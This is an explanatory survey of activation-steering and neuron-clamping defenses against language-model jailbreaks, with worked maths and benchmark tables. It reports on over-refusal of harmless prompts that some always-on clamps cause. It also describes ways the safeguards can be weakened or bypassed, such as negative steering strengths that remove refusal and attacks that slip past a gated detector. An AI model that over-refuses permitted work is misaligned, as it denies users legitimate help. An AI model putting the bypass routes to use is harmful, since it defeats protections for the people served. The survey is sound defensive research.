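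The edit can also be useful on top of safety training. It raised the DSR from 77.0% to 99.6% on a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had retrained to resist jailbreaks. The original Llama-3-8B reached 99.4% with the edit alone, so the retraining added only 0.2 percentage points once the edit was in place.

### Changing the strength and the share of dimensions

Raising α made the models refuse more attacks, but it also lowered the win rate, partly because the models began to refuse harmless requests. One example in the paper uses three requests: a plain request for a racist letter about a colleague's marriage, a past-tense question about how people wrote such letters, and a request for a friendly letter congratulating the colleague. With α at 0, the model refused the plain request but answered the past-tense version. At 0.28, it refused both and still wrote the friendly letter. At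 0.51, it refused all three.

A negative α has the opposite effect. At −0.6, the model began its reply to the plain request with an offer to help, so the attacker would not have needed a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues warn about this reversal. An operator who offers adjustable safety would therefore need to keep users from changing α freely.

The group also varied k. Editing 0.5% of the dimensions, about 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, did not meaningfully improve safety. Editing 1% or 5% balanced safety and utility well.

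The paper's two statements about editing all the dimensions are hard to reconcile. In one place it says that editing 5% of the dimensions performs almost identically to editing 100%, and in another that the win rate drops sharply at 100%. The length of the vector may explain this discrepancy. The full vector is longer than the masked one, so it changes the hidden state more at the same α. In the ten-dimensional example, the full edit has length 2 and the masked edit about 1.89, and the difference grows as the mask removes more of the vector.

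A fairer comparison varies α and compares the win rates for each k at the same DSR. The paper plots this for Llama-3.1-8B, and the results for k = 5% and k = 100% are nearly identical. On that model, masking therefore seems to preserve little more utility than a smaller α would.

Shen and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of dimensions at random. In the vast majority of cases, this did worse than choosing the largest entries. This may again be partly because a random 5% of the entries hold, on average, only 5% of the vector's squared length, so they need a larger α to push as far.

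### What "sparse" means here

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, about 5% of the entries in one vector were enough to produce most of its effect. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models encode safety in a small share of their dimensions.

A masked vector can work simply because it points in nearly the same direction as the full one. In the ten-dimensional example, the two entries kept account for 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89 of the squared length. The square root of this, 0.94, is the cosine similarity between the masked and full vectors, where 1 means identical directions. If all 4,096 entries of a real vector were equal in size, keeping 5% of them would give a similarity of only 0.22. Masking by size works best when a few entries are much larger than the rest, a pattern Shen and colleagues found in all the models they plotted.

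The 205 dimensions with large entries may also carry information about grammar, topic or tone, not just safety. To rule this out, researchers would have to disturb those dimensions and find that only refusals changed. The size of an entry is also an imperfect guide to relevance, because a dimension whose values vary widely for any reason tends to get a large entry in the first principal component.

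*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) tests how few dimensions of a difference-of-means refusal direction are enough to remove refusal from four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. The part of the hidden state that lies along the direction was subtracted, and the effect was measured by how often the models then answered harmful requests. Using only the largest entries of the direction, in about half of all dimensions, kept more than 90% of the effect. Using about 10% of the dimensions kept at most half of it.

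Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that they could drop 85% to 96% of the entries in their steering vectors and keep most of the effect. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, adding vectors to make the models refuse harmless requests or subtracting them to make the models answer harmful ones.

The type of edit may explain some of the difference. Researchers who add a vector can make up for missing entries by raising α, but the subtraction that Siu and colleagues used has no such setting. Neither study tested a defense against jailbreaks, so the evidence for Jailbreak Antidote's figure of 5% still comes mainly from its own experiments.

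Siu and colleagues also found evidence against a fixed set of safety dimensions. They examined what each attention and feed-forward component adds to the hidden state, and found that the largest contributions were not concentrated in the dimensions where the refusal direction has its large entries. They suggest that these few large entries appear only when many different contributions add up.

### Choosing dimensions for each token

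Jailbreak Antidote uses the same mask for every prompt, whereas *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) selects the dimensions to edit separately for each token. It starts with the difference of means between examples of desired and undesired text, such as polite and toxic writing, and edits only the dimensions that pass two tests.

The defender runs the static test once to find dimensions that carry information about the behavior. The test measures each dimension's AUROC, the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value in that dimension than a random desired one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the dimension is uninformative. GAPS keeps a dimension only if its AUROC is more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce. With 700 examples of each kind, that means below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. Unlike masking by size, this test does not favor a dimension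 merely because its values are large.

The dynamic test runs at every token. It models each dimension's values with two bell curves, one for desired text and one for undesired text, and allows the edit only if the current value fits the undesired curve better. For example, if a dimension averages 0 in desired text and 2 in undesired text, with equal spread, GAPS edits it only when its value is above 1.

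GAPS can be added to a gated edit such as CAST or DSAS, which scales the edit according to the output of a small trained detector. Fereidouni and colleagues tested it on toxic writing with Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text) by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

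The unedited Gemma-3 produced toxic text 6.52% of the time. DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS reduced it to 0.48%. Most of the gain from GAPS came from the dynamic test, which reduced the rate to 1.26% when added alone, compared with 2.06% for the static test alone. On Qwen-3 with DSAS, the dynamic test alone gave a lower rate (1.86%) than both tests together (2.32%).

Fereidouni and colleagues did not test GAPS on jailbreaks, and adapting it may be difficult. In their experiments, values typical of toxic text indicate that the model needs correcting. But a jailbroken model may have a hidden state close to that of a model answering a harmless question. If the defender treats compliance as the undesired behavior, the dynamic test could allow the edit in both cases, so the method would have to rely on the separate detector to protect harmless prompts.

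### Editing at most 100 activations

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUSteer, which edits even fewer values. It changes at most 100 across the whole model, taken from either the attention heads or the feed-forward blocks.

The researchers choose which values to edit by running the model on pairs of examples, such as a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. For each value, they calculate the share of pairs in which it is higher with the correct answer and the share in which it is lower. The larger share is its score, so a value that is higher in 900 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.9. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a ranking by size would favor late layers. Counting pairs avoids this.

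AUSteer then multiplies each chosen value instead of adding a constant to it:

x′ = x + γ × x

The multiplier γ is α times the score, with a minus sign if the value tends to be lower with correct answers. With α = 10 and a score of 0.9, γ is 9, and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5. A value close to zero changes little, so the size of the edit depends on the prompt. The scaling preserves the sign only of the values it amplifies, although the paper describes it as preserving the sign of the activation. If γ is −9, a value of 0.5 becomes −4.

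The strongest support for small edits comes from COPA, a test of reasoning about everyday causes and effects. Editing fewer than 100 of Llama-2-7B's 131,072 hidden-state values raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 82.8%. Accuracy fell to 77.2% with 200 edited values and 73.2% with 500, and editing 1,000 eliminated the gain.

On five reasoning and arithmetic tests, the same model averaged 56.0% without an edit and 61.3% with AUSteer. SADI, which edits whole attention heads, averaged 59.5%. Feng and colleagues tuned the number of values and the strength for each task, but tuning on only 100 examples gave almost the same average, 61.0%.

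The AUSteer paper does not report any jailbreak tests either. Its closest test measured toxic writing. On Llama-2-7B, AUSteer scored 89.7 and SADI scored 86.3, where higher scores mean less toxicity. The prompts in that test tend to draw out toxic text, but they do not disguise a request that the model would otherwise refuse. To use AUSteer as a jailbreak defense, researchers would need new pairs, for instance a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. They would also need to check whether the values chosen using plain requests still work when an attacker disguises the request.

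## Clamping and amplifying safety neurons

Jailbreak Antidote edits the hidden state, which all the layers share. Tripwire, the 2026 method from the lab that developed LED, instead edits neurons, each of which belongs to one layer. It holds a few thousand neurons at the values they usually take on harmful prompts, so that the model refuses.

### What a neuron is

A neuron is one unit of a layer's feed-forward block. It computes a single number, called its activation, from the whole hidden state, then adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to that number. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and showed human experts the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. The experts found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. For example, one neuron responded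 to text about television shows.

Unlike a neuron, a dimension of the hidden state has no weights of its own, so it cannot detect a pattern. Changing one neuron's activation usually changes many dimensions, because the neuron's vector has many nonzero entries.

In Llama and Qwen models, each unit multiplies two factors:

output = σ(g · x) × (v · x)

Here x is the hidden state entering the block, g and v are the unit's two lists of weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole product as one neuron. Zhao and colleagues count g · x and v · x as two separate neurons, so by their count Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 neurons, twice its number of units.

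### How Tripwire chooses its neurons

Zhao and colleagues run the model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 questions from MMLU, the knowledge test. They record every neuron's activation at the last token of each prompt, and then narrow the list in four steps:

1. Keep the neurons whose average activation is higher on harmful requests than on ordinary instructions.
2. Keep those for which a statistical test finds that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.
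3. Drop those that also respond strongly to the MMLU questions.
4. Rank the rest by AUROC, the measure GAPS uses for dimensions, here comparing harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and take the top 1,000 or 2,500.

The second step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally:

t = (H − O) / √(a²/200 + b²/200)

H and O are the neuron's averages on harmful and ordinary prompts, and a and b are the corresponding standard deviations. If H is 5, O is 1, and a and b are both 4, then t = 4/0.4 = 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

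With a million neurons, however, the usual 5% threshold would select about 50,000 even if none of them were related to harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keep the first k neurons. Under the procedure's standard assumptions, no more than 5% of the neurons kept should be false positives on average.

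The third step uses a ratio:

ρ = (U − O) / (H − O)

U is the neuron's average on the MMLU questions, and the cutoff for ρ is 0.5. Suppose again that H is 5 and O is 1. If U is 1.4, then ρ = (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1, and the neuron is kept because it responds to knowledge questions much as it does to ordinary instructions. If U is 4, then ρ = (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, and the neuron is excluded because it seems to matter for general tasks.

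The paper's title calls the selected neurons "statistically certified", but the test shows only that their activations differ between two sets of prompts. A neuron that responds to violent vocabulary, or to the typical wording of the harmful test set, would pass as easily as one that helps cause refusal. Zhao and colleagues also report that activations differ for almost every neuron, so the ranking probably affects which neurons are selected more than the t-test does.

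### The clamp

Tripwire clamps each selected neuron, replacing its activation at every token with its average over the 200 harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that these neurons both detect harmful requests and trigger refusal, so that holding them at their "harmful" values makes the model refuse as it learned to in safety training.

Some independent evidence supports the idea. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) set 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B to the values they had taken on harmful prompts, and the model then refused all six harmless test prompts. This shows that setting very few neurons can be enough to cause a refusal. However, the sample is small, and these neurons were all in the last fifth of the network, while Tripwire's are mostly in the middle and upper layers.

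Chen and colleagues needed many more neurons than Liu and colleagues. They took models that had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training, and copied in activations from safety-trained versions of the same models during text generation. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, reproduced over 90% of the safety gained in training. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons had no effect. Chen and colleagues may have needed more neurons because they had to supply safe behavior that the models lacked, whereas Liu and colleagues only had to trigger a refusal that had already been learned. If so, a clamp like Tripwire's should work poorly on models with little safety training, but all four of Tripwire's test models had been trained to refuse.

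A developer can also build the clamp into the weights. A neuron's activation is a(x) = w · x + b, where w is its list of weights and b its bias, a constant that is zero in many models. Let ā be the average at which the clamp holds it. The proof that the two versions are equivalent takes two lines:

1. With w = 0 and b = ā, the activation is a(x) = 0 · x + ā = ā for every input x, which is the clamped value.
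2. All other weights are unchanged, so each layer receives the same input in both versions and returns the same output, from the first layer to the last.

This requires the runtime clamp to cover the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the runtime clamp and the weight edit had almost the same MT-Bench scores. With 2,500 neurons, the clamp scored 4.85 and the weight edit 4.84. With 1,000 neurons, they scored 5.22 and 5.10. The two versions compute the same function, so the 0.12 gap at 1,000 neurons must come from something else, such as randomness in the replies or in the judge's ratings. Differences of roughly this size in these scores may therefore not be meaningful.

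### Results with the gate on and off

The gated form of Tripwire feeds the selected neurons' activations at the last prompt token into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum. The clamp switches on only if the classifier labels the prompt harmful.

Zhao and colleagues tested both forms against the four attacks they had used to retest LED. The table gives the results with 2,500 neurons, or 5,000 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The always-on figures are for the weight edit.

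| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, gated | ASR, always-on | MT-Bench, no defense | MT-Bench, gated | MT-Bench, always-on | Over-refusal, gated | Over-refusal, always-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 4.94 | 4.68 | 4.31 | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6.60 | 6.48 | 4.84 | 3.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 7.40 | 7.36 | 5.86 | 3.8% | 12.5% |
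| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 8.23 | 8.14 | 7.45 | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The gated and always-on clamps both blocked nearly all the attacks, but the always-on clamp harmed ordinary answers far more. On Llama-3.1-8B, turning the gate off lowered the attack success rate by only 0.2 percentage points but raised over-refusal from 3.1% to 31.3%.

The paper's text reports that the gated version reduces utility on this model by 4.7%, but the scores in its table, 6.60 and 6.48, imply 1.8%. The drop of 0.12 is no larger than the gap between the two equivalent versions of the 1,000-neuron clamp, so it may be mostly noise.

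Without the gate, editing neurons did not preserve the quality of ordinary answers better than editing whole layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, LED had a higher MT-Bench score than the always-on clamp and caused less over-refusal. The clamp did better than the always-on steering method from *Representation Engineering*, which gave the same model an MT-Bench score of 3.63 and an over-refusal rate of 65.0%.

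An operator who cannot run a detector can reduce the damage by clamping fewer neurons. With 1,000 neurons always clamped in Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 1.1%, the MT-Bench score was 5.10 and over-refusal was 8.8%. The smaller clamp was less effective on Llama-2-7B, where the ASR was 6.3%.

The gated version's low over-refusal depends on the detector recognizing harmless prompts. MT-Bench may be an easy test of this because its everyday questions are much like the ordinary instructions used to train the detector. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest, would be a harder test.

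### Comparison with neurons chosen by a probe

An earlier way to find safety neurons is to train a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from one layer's activations whether a prompt is harmful, then keep the neurons that the probe gives unusually large weights. Zhao and colleagues argue that these weights are unreliable because a layer has far more neurons than there are training prompts. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, the probe can put all the weight on either one and predict equally well.

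They clamped both kinds of selection without a gate. The probe's stricter setting chose the numbers of neurons shown here:

| Model | Selection | Neurons | ASR | MT-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Probe | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Tripwire | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tripwire | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
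| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tripwire | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

Tripwire's selection looks better on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it gave similar protection with about a quarter as many neurons and higher MT-Bench scores. On Llama-2-7B the scores were nearly equal, and the probe's neurons caused less over-refusal. The comparison changes both the selection method and the number of neurons. Clamping the probe's top 2,500 would have shown how much of the damage came from choosing the wrong neurons and how much from choosing too many.

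A looser probe setting selected 17,234 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Over-refusal fell from 50.0% to 22.5%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, to 3.15. Over-refusal was measured by searching for words such as "cannot", so the model may have written more nonsense rather than more helpful answers.

### Whether a prompt can suppress the signal

Zhao and colleagues write that the clamp guarantees that no adversarial prompt can suppress the harmfulness signal. For the always-on clamp, the first line of the proof establishes this for the clamped values themselves, because they are the same for every prompt.

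In gated mode, the guarantee holds only after the detector fires. The detector reads the neurons at their natural values, which depend on the prompt, so an attack that lowers them enough can pass as harmless and avoid the clamp. Consistent with this, the gated version had a slightly higher ASR than the always-on one on all four models and with both neuron counts, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The attacks were not designed to fool the detector, so these gaps do not show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

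Even when the clamp is on, a unit's output can vary with the prompt, because Tripwire may clamp only one of the unit's two factors. If the clamp holds the first factor at 2 (after the function σ), and the second is 3 on one prompt and −1 on another, the outputs are 6 and −2, so the unit pushes the hidden state in opposite directions on the two prompts. Clamping both factors would prevent this, but Tripwire selects each factor separately.

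Clamping guarantees the values of the selected neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that the model refuses, because the rest of the network also responds to the prompt and can outweigh those neurons. With the always-on clamp, 0.3% to 1.7% of attacks still succeeded when the larger number of neurons was clamped, and up to 6.3% succeeded with the smaller number.

### Multiplying activations instead of clamping them

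In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) multiply the activations of safety neurons instead of setting them to fixed values. They work with three models that accept text, images and audio: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6.

To find the safety neurons, they score each neuron by the size of its average contribution to the hidden state. In each layer, they take the top 3% on harmful prompts and remove any that are also in the top 3% on harmless prompts. They do this separately for text, images and audio, and keep only the neurons that appear in all three sets. They added a refusal instruction only to the harmful prompts, so some of the selected neurons may respond to that instruction rather than to harm.

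The edit is always on:

a′ = (1 + α) × a

SafeNexus uses α = 2, which triples each activation. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on plain harmful requests, and a jailbreak reduces it to 0.5. SafeNexus would raise it to 1.5, while a clamp would set it to 4. If the jailbreak reduced it to 0, tripling would do nothing. On a harmless prompt where the activation is 0.2, SafeNexus would raise it to 0.6, while an always-on clamp would set it to 4. Multiplying therefore changes activations less on harmless prompts, but it also adds less when an attack suppresses the neurons.

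When the harmful request combined text, an image and audio, the edit reduced the ASR from 40.0% to 12.6% on Qwen, from 32.6% to 5.4% on VITA and from 69.4% to 26.8% on MiniCPM. It also helped with video, although Yu and colleagues had used no video to find the neurons. On one set of video prompts, the ASR on Qwen fell from 30.6% to 13.9%. The tests did not include suffix attacks such as GCG, so they provide little basis for comparing SafeNexus with Tripwire.

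The side effects were small. Over-refusal on a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions rose from 41.3% to 42.0% on Qwen and from 20.0% to 23.0% on VITA. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose by about one percentage point or less on both, though such a test would not reveal damage to longer answers. Strengthening the edit by raising α above 2 made both safety and accuracy worse.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the weights of the same neurons, which make up less than 0.05% of the language model's parameters. With text, image and audio combined, this reduced the ASR to 3.6% on Qwen, 1.2% on VITA and 6.4% on MiniCPM, so scaling all the neurons by a single multiplier is evidently not the best way to use them.

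*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate multiplier for each neuron. It adjusts both safety neurons and "utility" neurons, which contribute to good answers to harmless questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate from 10.8% to 49.7% on a set of jailbreak prompts and from 2% to 3% on harmless prompts. The MMLU score fell from 64.4% to 60.9%.

Adjusting more safety neurons increased protection but made the text worse. With 500 utility neurons, going from 500 to 2,000 safety neurons raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 41.3% to 83.7%. It also lowered the entropy of answers to harmless prompts from 6.08 to 4.26 bits, so their wording was more repetitive. With the trained adjustment removed, the refusal rate reached 93.7%, but entropy on jailbreak prompts was only 1.67 bits, compared with 6.83 for the unedited model. Some of these "refusals" may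 have been repetitive nonsense, because the classifier counted replies as refusals if it judged them safe.

The two groups of neurons also overlap. Pan and colleagues found 64 to 104 neurons in both groups, depending on how many they selected. Chen and colleagues found that many neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness, but that safety and helpfulness required different activation patterns from them. This helps explain why an always-on clamp damages ordinary answers even after a filter like ρ has removed the most obviously shared neurons.

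### Suppressing harmful content instead of triggering refusal

TraceRouter takes the opposite approach to Tripwire. Instead of strengthening the neurons that signal harm, it weakens those that carry harmful content toward the answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter*, first look for the layer where harmful meaning begins to affect the model's attention. They use a sparse autoencoder to find neurons there that respond to harmful content, set them to zero and measure which neurons in later layers change most. These form the pathway, and the edit scales their activations:

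a′ = (1 − λ) × a

With λ = 1, the activation becomes zero. With λ = 2, which worked best in the paper's experiments on an image generator, an activation of 3 becomes −3, so the edit reverses the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it.

Shi and colleagues report that TraceRouter raised the average defense success rate across five attacks from 63.2% to 99.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 6.6% to 98.8% on Mistral-7B. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN and "prefill", in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

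The Tripwire study found a much larger loss of capability. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, TraceRouter reduced ASR to between 1.2% and 4.9% but lowered MT-Bench scores by 11% to 20%. Both results could be right, because choosing the correct letter on a knowledge test takes only one token, while MT-Bench requires full written answers, which give an edit more chances to degrade the output. The models also differed, and Zhao and colleagues ran TraceRouter with its default settings.

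Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to suppression itself. They argue that harmful content can take many routes through a network, so a defender has to block all of them and disturbs ordinary processing in doing so, whereas triggering refusal takes only one steady signal. Their figures do not support this explanation well, because they compare always-on TraceRouter with the gated version of Tripwire. Without its gate, Tripwire scored lower than TraceRouter on Llama-3.1-8B, at 4.84 against 5.59, and the two were within about 0.1 on the other three models. Ungated Tripwire stopped more attacks on all four, but it also refused 12.5% to 31.3% of harmless questions, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for TraceRouter. Most of Tripwire's advantage in ordinary answers therefore seems to come from the detector, and a gated version of TraceRouter might gain as much.

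## Steering through sparse autoencoder features

Clamping a neuron can have side effects because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions and so stores them as overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these directions so that a defender can edit the ones related to refusal without changing the others.

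### What a sparse autoencoder does

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model represents three concepts in it as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Lowering the first number weakens the first concept but also strengthens the other two. However, if only one concept is present at a time, the direction of the hidden state shows which one.

Sparse autoencoders depend on this. Researchers train them on the hidden states of a finished language model. The encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

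z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of learned weights, the b's are learned constants, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 4,096 numbers, while z has about 131,000 in one public autoencoder, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Training typically minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

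Each feature has a column in W_dec, which is the vector it adds to ĥ when active. To steer the model, a defender changes selected entries of z and decodes the result. Because ĥ never matches h exactly, the usual procedure also computes the error e = h − ĥ and adds it back after the edit. Without this step, the model would lose the information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

The training uses no labels, so the defender still has to work out which features matter for refusal.

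### Clamping one refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidate features to a high value and measured how often the model refused harmful prompts. For the main experiments, they chose the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect and clamped it at 10 or 12 for every prompt.

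The table compares this edit with a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. WildGuard is a test set that includes disguised prompts, both harmful and harmless. Crescendo is an attack spread over several turns of conversation, and GSM8K tests arithmetic.

| Measure | No defense | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, harmful WildGuard prompts | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
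| ASR, Crescendo | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Refusals, harmless WildGuard prompts | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Clamping blocked many more harmful WildGuard prompts than the system prompt did, but at the higher setting it roughly halved the benchmark scores. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lower scores came from more mistakes rather than over-refusal. On MMLU, for example, the model chose option C much more often than any other.

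Clamping a feature related to Western philosophy could lower the scores even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents. A similar edit on Llama-3.1-8B raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

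### How CC-Delta chooses its features

Assogba and colleagues look for features that change when a jailbreak is present, rather than features that are active during a refusal. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak wrapper:

1. Encode both prompts at one middle layer. In the wrapped prompt, use only the tokens of the request and ignore the rest of the wrapper.
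2. Average each feature's activation over these tokens, then subtract the average in the wrapped prompt from the average in the plain one.
3. Discard features whose difference is nonzero in more than 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect the style of the wrappers.
4. Test whether each remaining feature shifts consistently in one direction, and discard those that do not.
5. Divide the size of each feature's median shift by the standard deviation of its shifts, rank the features by the result and keep the top n.

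The request has the same words in both prompts, but its hidden states differ because each one also depends on the tokens before it. Comparing them therefore shows how the wrapper changes the model's representation of the request.

Step 4 uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which drops differences of zero and ranks the others by absolute size. If a feature's differences over four pairs are 4, 3, 2 and −1, the positive ones have ranks 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9, and the negative one has rank 1. For a feature with no consistent shift, the two sums would be about equal. The test suits sparse features because it does not assume the differences follow a bell curve. Assogba and colleagues run it in both directions and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%. Tripwire also uses this procedure.

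The edit then shifts the selected features, decodes the result and restores the error:

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ)

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e

Here Δ lists each feature's average on plain requests minus its average on wrapped ones, and the mask m keeps only the n selected features. The edit therefore moves a jailbreak's features back toward their values for a plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse.

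### Why the edit is one fixed vector

This procedure can be simplified. Replacing e with h − (W_dec z + b_dec) gives

h′ = W_dec (z + α(m ⊙ Δ)) + b_dec + h − W_dec z − b_dec

h′ = h + α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ)

The terms containing z cancel because the decoder is affine, meaning it only multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds a constant. This leaves h plus a vector v = α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ), which is the same for every token and every prompt. The defender can therefore compute v once and add it to h without running the autoencoder. In tests on four models, the hidden states with and without the autoencoder differed by less than 2 parts in 10 million on average.

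At runtime, CC-Delta is therefore the same kind of edit as adding a refusal direction. It is always on, and although CC-Delta selects v sparsely, the edit itself is dense because a feature's vector normally has nonzero entries in most dimensions. Jailbreak Antidote, which does not use an autoencoder, changes far fewer entries in the hidden state.

If the mask included every feature, v would be α times the difference between the average reconstructed hidden states of the plain and wrapped requests. This is close to an ordinary difference of means, so any advantage over dense steering must come mainly from the choice of features and tokens.

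*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) also decodes a small set of features into a dense vector, but selects them by how far they would move the model's pattern of active features toward a target. The clamp used by O'Brien and colleagues adds an amount that depends on the feature's current activation, rather than a fixed vector. Clamping a feature at 12 adds 12 times its vector if the feature was inactive, but only twice its vector if its activation was already 10.

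### Results on fixed attacks

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models, using 808 harmful requests and twelve fixed attacks (six wrappers and six re-writers). They trained on half the requests with only five of the wrappers, which gave 2,020 pairs of prompts, and tested on the other half. The closest comparison is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a dense difference of means at the same layer.

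Their safety score is 100% minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as rated by two automated judges. Utility is the average of MMLU, IFEval and the fluency of the model's replies to the plain harmful requests. For each method, they report the settings that score highest on safety without lowering any single utility measure by more than a set limit. The table shows results for a limit of 10 percentage points and for no limit.

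| Model | Safety, no defense | Safety, CAA (10-point limit) | Safety, CC-Delta (10-point limit) | Safety, CC-Delta (no limit) | Utility, no defense | Utility, CC-Delta (10-point limit) | Utility, CC-Delta (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 99.6 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 98.9 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 99.3 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 31.2 |
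| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 99.2 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 36.5 |

The settings that scored near 99% are not usable as a defense, because fluency was below 20% on all four models and zero on two of them, so most replies were too garbled to be harmful. With the 10-point limit, CC-Delta improved safety by 7 to 17 points. It clearly beat CAA on Llama and Qwen, but by only 0.4 points on Gemma-2-9B.

Simpler defenses were competitive with CC-Delta. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly raised the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B to 77.3 with no loss of utility, which is higher than CC-Delta's score under the 10-point limit. On the other three models, the reminder gave less protection than CC-Delta. Screening prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, an external classifier, gave safety scores of 79 to 84 and beat CC-Delta under the same limit on all four models. That comparison favors the classifier,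 because Assogba and colleagues gave it the undefended model's utility score, which doesn't account for any harmless prompts it blocked.

Under the 10-point limit, CC-Delta mainly weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. A jailbreak wrapper is a set of instructions, for example to play a character or use a certain format, so an edit that counters wrappers may also make the model less responsive to harmless instructions. Over-refusal was a smaller problem. On OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, compliance fell more slowly than IFEval scores as safety rose.

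### Unseen attacks and PAIR

CC-Delta also worked on attacks missing from its training data: the six re-writers and a wrapper that hides the request in a list of JSON examples. On these attacks, it had a better trade-off between safety and utility than CAA on all four models. On Gemma-2-9B, CAA did better against the wrappers used in training, so CC-Delta's advantage on that model was limited to new attacks.

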